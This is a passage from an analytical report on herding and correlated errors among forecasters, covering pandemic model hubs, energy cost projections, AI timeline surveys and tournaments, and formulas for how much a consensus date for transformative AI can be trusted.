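Dudley and Eisenberg correlated the errors of each pair of models in American case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2022. A correlation of 1 means that two models' errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into four groups, the average within groups was 0.91.

If *n* models have errors of the same typical size and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average, as a share of one model's error, is

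√(*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*).

The table applies this formula to a correlation of 0.6. The effective number is how many independent models would give an equally accurate average.

| Number of models | Error if independent | Error if the correlation is 0.6 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 1.7 |

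With this correlation, averaging 28 models reduces error less than averaging two independent ones would. The formula also roughly matches the American hub's accuracy. If each model's error is 87% of the baseline's, the error of an average of 28 should be about 68% of the baseline's, and it was 66%. The match may be partly luck, because the correlation comes from case forecasts and the accuracy figures from death forecasts.

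Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much the correlation among models reduced accuracy. They calculate that 28 independent models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would have a combined error of about 3% of the baseline's. They divide by 28, but the typical error falls with the square root of the number of models, so the correct figure is about 18%. The loss of accuracy is still large. They attribute the correlation to similar methods and the same surveillance data, though a correlation alone cannot rule out copying.

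Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, tested combinations of different numbers of models on European data from March 2021 to March 2022. Most of the improvement was reached with four models, as the table would suggest. But combining different types of model did not clearly work better than combining models of one type, and accuracy had no clear relationship with how far apart the models' predictions were.

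This is a problem for the advice to seek out diverse models, but it doesn't show that independence is worthless. A statistical model and one built on the biology of infection count as different types even if both rely on the same case counts and assume that current trends will continue. The German and Polish study gives a small contrary example. Its organisers left one death model out of the official combination because it seemed too similar to another. Including it would have made the combined forecast more accurate, even though the model on its own was less accurate than the combination.

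### The first months and later waves

If forecasters herded because they lacked a precedent, one might expect the spread of their forecasts to have grown relative to their errors during 2020, as they learned a great deal about the virus. No study seems to have tracked the ratio of spread to error from the first months through the later waves, and the partial evidence shows no steady trend.

In the American survey, the top of the combined range for total deaths fell from 1.7 million on 30 March to 517,000 on 20 April, then rose to 1.2 million on 4 May. Over the same period, the forecasters went from giving the smallest and largest possible numbers to giving percentiles, and the May survey used different percentiles. It is therefore unclear how much of the movement reflects changing opinions.

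Accuracy did not improve steadily either. Coroneo and colleagues reported in 2021 that teams beat the benchmark at longer horizons "in particular during the first wave", though the abstract of the paper's 2022 version omits this. In December 2021, with almost two years of data, the CDC stopped publicising case forecasts because they were unreliable. Australia had a small group of teams working under a government contract instead of an open hub. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (2026) reports that their combined forecast did worst in the first Omicron wave.

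A new variant can make much of the earlier data obsolete, so forecasters may lose their precedent again in the middle of a pandemic. To see how experience affects herding, it would therefore be better to compare the first weeks of each new variant with the weeks after forecasters had learned how fast it spread. Comparing 2020 with 2021 is too crude to show that effect.

Simulated epidemics could provide a benchmark for a study of herding. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* reports that the spread of the individual forecasts was related to the later error of the combined forecast. If spread predicted error much less well among real teams, those teams might be imitating one another, although faulty data could also weaken the relationship.

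### Copying, bad counts and guesses about behaviour

Faulty counts can push forecasts in the same direction. On 12 October 2020, German forecasters' data initially showed no new cases or deaths, and a later correction added 2,467 cases and six deaths. In early January 2021, all the models predicted that German deaths would start to fall two to three weeks earlier than they did. Bosse and colleagues suspect that missing reports over Christmas skewed at least some of these forecasts.

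Shared assumptions about behaviour can cause larger errors. Suppose cases have been growing by 30% a week and reached 10,000 this week. A model that extends this growth will forecast 16,900 weekly cases two weeks from now. If people start staying at home and cases fall by 20% a week instead, there will be 6,400. Every team that assumed unchanged behaviour will have forecast about 2.6 times the actual number.

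McAndrew and Reich's survey of 4 May 2020 shows how much such assumptions matter. Forecasters predicted daily cases in Texas in mid-June under two policies. Their combined forecast was 1,358 if the state loosened its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Two forecasters with the same view of the virus could therefore have differed by about 65% because they expected different policies. Asking for a forecast under each policy helps to distinguish disagreement about the disease from disagreement about what governments will do.

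The hub archives contain dated forecasts with full sets of probabilities, so researchers could look for the different patterns that these explanations predict.

| Cause of similar errors | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Faulty counts | Errors shrink when researchers rerun the models on corrected data |
| Unchanged behaviour assumed | Forecasts are too low while cases rise and too high after they peak, even from models that nobody adjusts |
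| Imitation | Teams move towards last week's combined forecast by more than their own new information justifies |

Imitation would be the hardest to establish, because noise and slow updating can also make a team seem to move towards the others. Models that run without human adjustment could serve as a control group. Suppose that from one week to the next, unadjusted models close 30% of their gap with the previous combined forecast, while teams that adjust their models by hand close 40%. Imitation could then explain at most the extra 10 percentage points, provided the two groups were otherwise similar. Even this difference might reflect honest learning, or news of a lockdown that the unadjusted models did not include.

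Poor records of how teams worked would limit a study of herding in these forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* notes that teams gave limited descriptions of their methods and changed those methods over time. One of the most accurate teams combined three machine-learning models and chose their weights by hand each week, based on the previous week's performance. Researchers would need to know whether such a team had also looked at the hub's combined forecast before choosing the weights, and the archive may not include that information.

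## Forecasts of new technology and of AI

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks whether they were right, but people who forecast the progress of a technology may wait ten years or more, so few of them have a complete record. Solar power forecasters do have one, and nearly all of them erred in the same direction.

### Solar power

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, the large models of energy and the economy that inform much of climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and every projection was below 6% a year, or 46% over the decade. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade.

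Projections of solar power's growth were also too low. Year after year, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency had new installations levelling off near their current rate, and installations kept growing. (The agency says its scenarios describe the effects of existing policies and are not forecasts, but many readers treated them as forecasts.)

Imitation may have contributed, since modelling teams read one another's papers and borrow assumptions. But many models also set a minimum cost for solar power, or a cap on how fast it could spread. A team running such a model would have got a low projection even if it had never seen another team's. The 2,905 projections also came from far fewer models, because teams ran each model many times under different policies.

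Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) offer better evidence in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. For six energy technologies, they compared the costs observed in 2019 with earlier expert forecasts and with the results of simple formulas, such as one that assumes cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The formulas came closer, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Herding can't affect a formula, so at least part of the shared error had another cause. Meng and colleagues point to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector.

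Solar power also had a usable precedent. Its cost had been falling by roughly 10% a year for decades, and anyone who extended that trend in 2010 would have predicted a fall of about 65% by 2020. The modellers gave this record too little weight. Experts can therefore all underestimate a technology without herding, even when the past is a fairly good guide.

### A tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament on questions with much less precedent, including whether AI would cause human extinction. The participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-run questions) and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first forecast alone, then joined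 online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, before the organisers mixed the two. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

Experts and superforecasters ended far apart on the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with median estimates of 3% and 0.38% respectively, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The participants had four months to talk and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

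If each side had thought the other as well informed as itself, both should have ended near 1.1%, which is what averaging their log odds gives. They evidently gave each other's views very little weight. Few questions have less precedent than human extinction, so this is decent evidence against the idea that people who lack a precedent simply move towards whatever others think.

It is weaker evidence about conformity within each group. A superforecaster who moved from 2% to 0.5% after talking to other superforecasters would have reduced disagreement within that group and widened its gap with the experts. Comparing forecasts from before and after the first group discussions could reveal such moves, though forecasters would also make them if they had learned something from the discussion.

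### Paying people to predict one another

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward people for being right about extinction. For long-range questions, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed measuring, among other things, how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. The hope is that someone who understands a subject and the arguments about it will also know what other careful people conclude.

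A badly designed reward of this kind would cause herding. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is 3%, she expects the others' median to be 1%, and her penalty is the square of her distance from that median. If she can give only one number, she will say 1%. If half the penalty depends on the median and half on the truth, she will say 2%. If everyone's reward depends only on matching everyone else, they can agree on any number they all expect, so the group may settle on whichever figure is most prominent.

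Asking for two numbers removes this incentive. In the tournament, people gave their own probability and separately predicted what others would say, so the reward for predicting others gave them no reason to shade their own forecasts. It also gave them no direct reason to be careful about those forecasts. Someone who had just worked out the likely median might still have drifted towards it without meaning to, but the eightfold gap suggests that the two groups drifted little towards each other.

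Asking forecasters for both their own forecast and the median they expect could also help researchers test for herding. In most studies, researchers have to guess which consensus a forecaster had in mind, and the result can depend on the guess. With paired answers, the forecaster states that consensus herself. If her own forecast moved with the median she expected even when she had heard no new argument, imitation would be a plausible explanation.

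### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
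| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But rapid progress in language models drove all four. If that progress was a single surprise, the chance of all four could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The forecasts still look poor, but they are much weaker evidence of a general failing than four separate mistakes would be.

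Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

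The two groups did not persuade each other about extinction, but their forecasts were wrong in the same direction on AI and again on climate technology. A common cause, such as the public information available in 2022, fits this better than a general wish to conform. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. If everyone had copied the same number, the median would have been no more accurate, so at least some of their errors offset each other. Even so, the median did not outperform an algorithm that extended the current trend.

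The early results did not help settle the argument about extinction either. People who had been more accurate in the short run did not hold systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, so someone who wanted to follow the better-informed side could not have identified it from those results.

### The same people asked again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, which repeated a question from the first round. Panellists gave probabilities for the size of AI's impact by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. The table gives the average expected level among the 264 experts and superforecasters who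 answered in both rounds.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

The gap between the groups halved, but a shrinking gap is weak evidence that one group copied the other. Superforecasters could have copied the experts, because the institute publishes the results. But the weighting rule gives the same pattern without any copying. If both groups had seen new evidence pointing to level 8.24 and given it a weight of 53%, they would have moved by exactly these amounts. This doesn't prove that they reacted to the same evidence, because it is easy to find two numbers that fit two changes.

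About 74% of the panellists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one, so there was no general shift in one direction either.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical answers to another question. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the long-run rate METR published in 2025, so forecasters who applied that rate would have reached the same answer independently.

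Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The two groups' forecasts were close to each other and on track to be much too low, probably because both groups used the same sensible method just as the trend was steepening.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most of the forecasts he scored erred in the same direction, underestimating AI progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders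 were the main group to overestimate progress, and Todd judges that they were only a little too optimistic.

Todd, who was on the panel, explains why his forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable when either trend could have been right. If many panellists did the same, their forecasts would all have been too low once the faster trend continued, even if none of them had copied the others. His account isn't conclusive, because people may not notice when they are imitating others.

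The outcomes of some questions on the panel depend on other people's opinions. The institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that they would agree before 2100 and, if so, expected it to happen in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. To answer this question, panellists have to guess what their colleagues will say. If they later herd when judging whether such AI has arrived, they will change the outcome as well as the forecasts.

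### Whose timelines people follow

People who discuss AI often ask each other for their "timelines", meaning when they expect some level of AI to arrive. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums where such discussions are common answered a survey asking whose timelines they deferred to most, second-most and third-most.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report estimating when AI might affordably match the human brain's computing power. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent writers on AI risk, came next, well ahead of everyone else. Giving more points for a first choice than for a third hardly changed the results. The organisers also grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views depended on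 similar arguments, so there were fewer independent sources than names on even this short list.

One organiser had worried that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when all of them might trace back to the same ten or so people, a number that was a guess. The survey supports the general concern, since a few names dominated the answers, but it doesn't show how common the problem was, because respondents chose to take part and ranked people without saying how much weight they gave them. Respondents may also have overstated their independence, which is flattering to claim. One respondent later wrote that they had perhaps been too eager to claim a view of their own, and that dates from Cotra and Kokotajlo had reached them through other people.

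When people defer to someone better informed and pass the number on, others can count one opinion several times, even though such deference isn't herding in the narrow sense. Suppose a newcomer's own estimate is 2060, and five acquaintances all tell her 2040. If the six opinions are equally precise and independent, her best estimate is about 2043. If all five acquaintances got their date from Cotra, she has heard one opinion five times, and her best estimate is 2050.

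In 2026, people on the same forums argued about whether to defer to superforecasters on AI. Those against it pointed out that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated results on AI benchmarks, and argued that a good record in geopolitics doesn't transfer to AI. They also thought that a community learns more if its members form their own views, because when people defer, fewer new ideas circulate and the reasons behind a forecast become less clear.

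The other side replied that nobody has a proven record in all the areas that matter, which include research, regulation and the spread of technology. They added that an average of partly independent opinions probably beats any single person's, and that a lack of clear experts doesn't make one's own opinion much better. They also argued that views that feel independent may come from the people one happens to talk to. This last point seems right to me about herding, because asking people to ignore the consensus does not make their information independent if they have all read the same essays.

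One participant in a discussion of timelines said that the probabilities he usually stated were closer to his independent view than to the view he held after taking other people's into account, because he wanted to avoid a chain of deference. This is mild anti-herding as this report uses the term, but the motive is neither prizes nor publicity. If the consensus is 2040, his own analysis gives 2030 and he thinks the two are equally reliable, his best estimate is 2035. If he says 2032 instead, his forecast is worse but gives his listeners better information, provided that they know he is doing this.

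### A good year for benchmarks

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the end of 2024 to forecast the following year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the answers of 421 respondents with what happened.

| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
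| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

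The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were far from a random sample. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. People recruited through the same channels can hold similar views without having influenced one another.

Respondents forecast most benchmarks well, so a group with similar views can still produce a good median. They did worse on AI's wider effects. Their forecast for the share of Americans who would name technology as the top problem was about three times the actual share, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate.

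Part of the revenue error came from the questionnaire, which gave current revenue as $4.7 billion. That total used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and by the end of the year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the number in the question. The same multiple of the correct number is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. All 421 people saw that figure, so it could have lowered every forecast without anyone seeing another person's answer.

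The rest of the shortfall came from growth that almost nobody expected. Many respondents who explained their reasoning assumed revenue would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well than benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Several respondents also forecast cautiously on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking skill.

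A tendency to copy others would not alone explain why the same group was accurate on FrontierMath but far off on revenue. Poor data and an unusual rise in sales explain the difference more easily. Still, neither accuracy nor error shows whether respondents copied each other. If they had all taken their FrontierMath forecast from one well-informed person, the median would have looked just as accurate.

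### The revisions of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Other people also revised their forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

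AI forecasters had shifted their predictions together before, both earlier and later. The forecasts in this table cover different milestones, so the direction of each change matters more than the dates.

| Period | Change |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that outperforms the best programmers slipped to 2029 and Eli Lifland's to about 2032; the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI about two years later, to 2033 |
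| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | The AI Futures Project's dates moved slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The AI Futures Project's dates moved sharply earlier |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to *AI 2027*, quotes Kokotajlo as attributing the delay in 2025 to better models and somewhat slower progress than expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the change on Metaculus. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. Their revisions therefore followed published measurements in both directions, as one would hope of people responding to evidence.

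They say the biggest influence in November was a METR report published five days earlier. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and interviews with staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR estimated that since October 2025 a combined score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

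The AI Futures Project used this to estimate how much AI was speeding up its own development. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that to the old pace gives about 1.7. In the project's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. Someone who takes the report at face value has good reason to revise their forecast substantially.

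The estimate depends on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. When METR changed them, the increase in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Combined with the 80% guess, that range gives an AI-driven pace of about 1.1 to 2.5. In the public version, METR also removed the evidence that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. Outside forecasters who relied on the report were all using the same estimate, and most of them couldn't check an important part of it.

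The AI Futures Project tried several other methods, most of which gave a date in 2027 for the milestone, and one of which gave mid-2028. These methods are not fully independent, because several of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about its own work, and an error in either source would affect several results at once. The forecasters also work as a team, and they present their agreement as the result of a joint analysis, not separate ones.

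Forecasters can also make similar revisions because they saw the same evidence, without imitating each other. Those responding to the METR report should have revised soon after 5 November, and those copying the AI Futures Project only after the 10th. Five days is a short gap, and a forecast published later in the month could have either cause. Dated private drafts would be much more informative than publication dates.

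Imitation also doesn't seem necessary to explain the size of the changes. Suppose someone raised their probability that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027 from 30% to 55%. By Bayes' rule, this is justified if the report was just under three times as likely in a world where the milestone was that close as in one where it wasn't. That seems a reasonable reading of a large and unexpected acceleration. When the AI Futures Project restricted its model to futures that matched the acceleration, the median date was February 2027, and the group's new forecasts are not obviously more extreme than that.

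If people were copying a prominent forecast, they should also have ended up near it wherever they started. Not everyone did. Members of the AI Futures Project still gave chances from 35% to 65% that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, moved in the same direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also notes that many people were sceptical.

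Mowshowitz argues that many of these people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing fast internal progress. The forecasters could reply that companies have reasons to exaggerate and that METR was a more credible source. But it may also have become safer to publish an early date once a respected evaluator had provided grounds for it. In that case, forecasters were herding before November, by publishing later dates than they privately believed, and the sudden shift was the end of the herding. Published forecasts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

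A correction to METR's estimate would provide a natural test. If METR halved its estimate of the speed-up, forecasters who had moved because of the report should promptly move part of the way back, while imitators would wait to see what others did. The Forecasting Research Institute could run a cleaner test on its panel by showing every member the next METR report, showing a randomly chosen half the AI Futures Project's revised dates as well, and asking everyone for a new forecast. Any extra movement towards those dates in the half that saw them would measure the influence of the other forecasters. To find out whether that influence was herding or honest learning, the institute would also have to vary whether members answered under their own names.

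## How much weight a consensus on transformative AI can carry

Anyone who plans around a consensus date for transformative AI needs to know how wrong that date could be, which depends on how similar the forecasters' errors are.

### What a hundred forecasters are worth

Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate, so that their errors all have the same variance, *v*, and none of them is biased. Each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The error of their average forecast combines *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rv*, all divided by *n*², so its variance is

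*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have an error variance of *v* / *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the effective number of forecasters.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

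If the correlation is 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones (100 / 30.7), and if it is 0.6, to about 1.7 (100 / 60.4). Recruiting more forecasters hardly helps, because dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*), which can't exceed 1 / *r*.

Clemen and Winkler wrote in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". In an extreme case from their *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986), the errors of four leading models of the American economy had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. By the formula, the four were worth between 1.0 and 1.2 independent models.

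The same limit applies to probabilities. Suppose ten experts start from even odds, and each concludes from the evidence that there is a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2040. If they all had separate evidence, someone who combined it should be 98% sure. With a correlation of 0.6, the model in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) would give only about 65%.

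Nobody can measure *r* for the date of transformative AI, because there is only one such date and it hasn't arrived. The nearest substitute is the correlation measured on other questions, such as the 0.60 among American models of COVID-19 cases. The formula also leaves out any bias that all forecasters share on every question, which averaging can't reduce.

Imitation, shared models and shared evidence all raise *r*. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu modelled judges who each weigh several cues. They found that the correlation among the cues was central to how closely the judges agreed. None of the model's five parameters involves one judge influencing another. Forecasters of AI rely on cues such as computing power, benchmark scores and company revenue, which have been rising together.

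A consensus can therefore be fragile without any herding. Suppose shared evidence causes 30% of the variance of each forecaster's error, shared models cause 20%, copying causes 10%, and the remaining 40% is unique to that forecaster. The correlation between any two forecasters' errors is then 0.6. If copying stopped and nothing else changed, the correlation would drop to 0.56, and the effective number of independent forecasters among 100 would rise only from 1.7 to 1.8.

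### The date, the spread and the revisions

People use a consensus for its central date, for the spread of forecasts around that date, and as new information when it changes. Correlated errors harm the central date least. If each of 100 forecasters is typically wrong by ten years and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the consensus is typically wrong by 7.8 years, compared with one year if their errors were independent.

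The correlation alone doesn't show whether the consensus date is too early or too late. If every forecaster who was eight years too late had been eight years too early instead, *r* would be the same. Judging the direction takes other evidence, such as forecasters' record of underestimating AI performance on benchmarks. That record is only a weak reason to expect transformative AI sooner than the consensus date, because changing the economy also depends on regulation, investment and how quickly firms adopt the technology.

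Correcting for an average bias may also leave most of the error on a particular question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this with AI models that estimated quantities such as those in science quizzes. A correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias, but it didn't reduce the error shared by all of a model's answers to the same question.

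The spread of forecasts loses the most reliability, because a shared error moves every forecast together and leaves the spread unchanged. The table continues the example.

| 100 forecasters, each typically wrong by ten years before any herding | Spread of published dates, in years | Typical error of the consensus, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
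| The same, and everyone moves halfway to the average | 3.2 | 7.8 |

Herding does further harm by hiding the fragility. In the last row the consensus is no more accurate than before, but the forecasters seem to agree twice as closely. (If they moved towards an out-of-date consensus instead of the current average, its accuracy would suffer too.)

The difference matters for planning. Suppose the central date is 2040 and a government needs to be ready five years before transformative AI arrives. If it treated the 100 forecasts in the second row as independent, it would divide the spread by ten, the square root of the number of forecasts, and conclude that the consensus was accurate to within about eight months. But with a typical error of 7.8 years, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that transformative AI arrives before 2035.

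Forecasters' own probabilities are a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of their central dates. An honest forecaster in the example would give a range wide enough for errors of ten years, including the error she shares with the other forecasters. Averaging all the forecasters' probabilities gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 11.8 years, which is somewhat too wide. Relying on these probabilities works only if forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, and the British experts who forecast the pandemic gave ranges that were much too narrow.

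Changes in the consensus have one advantage over its level, because a constant error cancels out. If every forecaster's date is eight years later than the evidence supports in both January and June, a two-year shift between the surveys can still be a sound response to new evidence. But if they all misread that new evidence in the same way, the shift will be wrong too.

A reader who already knows the evidence behind a consensus can easily count it twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of some milestone by the end of 2027, and a new report justifies raising it to 55%. She then learns that ten respected forecasters have made similar revisions. If she treats their revisions as further evidence, equal in strength to the report, she will go to 78%, even though all ten may have read only the same report. If she hadn't read it, their revisions would give her new evidence, but together they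 would still count as only one piece of evidence.

News coverage can add its own errors. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that recent articles about its forecasts, including one in the *Guardian*, contained substantial errors. Anyone following the consensus through headlines should check what the forecasters predicted before and whether the old and new dates are for the same milestone.

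### Why ignoring the consensus is usually worse

Correlated errors don't justify ignoring the consensus. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the squared error of the consensus is never larger than the average squared error of its members.

However, the advantage of averaging can be small. With 100 forecasters, the average has a typical error 22% below a single member's when the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and only 5% below when it is 0.9. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites analyses of professional forecasts in which the crowd's advantage over a randomly chosen member was often modest.

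A reader whose own date for transformative AI is typically off by ten years, as the 100 forecasters' dates are, would do better to adopt the consensus, which is typically off by 7.8 years, than to rely on her own date. If her errors are independent of theirs, she does best by giving the consensus a weight of 62% and her own date the rest, which reduces her typical error to 6.1 years. If she has instead read the same things as everyone else, she is in effect the 101st forecaster and should give her own date a weight of about 1%.

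That argument fails when she knows what the shared error is. Suppose nearly everyone's date depends on one report, and she finds a mistake in it that makes the date six years too late. She should move the date six years earlier. Averaging her corrected date with the consensus would put half of the error back, and the number of people who relied on the report doesn't justify that.

It can also fail when some forecasters are known to be much better than others. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament about new business ventures in which combined forecasts rarely beat the best single forecaster, and often became worse when they included weak forecasters. But it was clear who the best forecaster was only after the outcomes were known. There are no outcomes yet for transformative AI, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, neither side of the argument about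 extinction was more accurate on short-run questions.

A forecast with a smaller squared error does not always lead to a better decision. If half the forecasters expect transformative AI in 2030 and half in 2060, a government that would suffer far more from being unprepared than from preparing too early should pay particular attention to the chance that it arrives in 2030, rather than to the average of 2045.

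### Language models as forecasters

AI models can produce many forecasts at low cost, but different models may make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

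The three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones by the formula, slightly fewer than Spiro's figure of 1.3. Spiro compares the correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Each model's error here is its probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for all three models, so the comparison is fair only if researchers calculated the human values in the same way.

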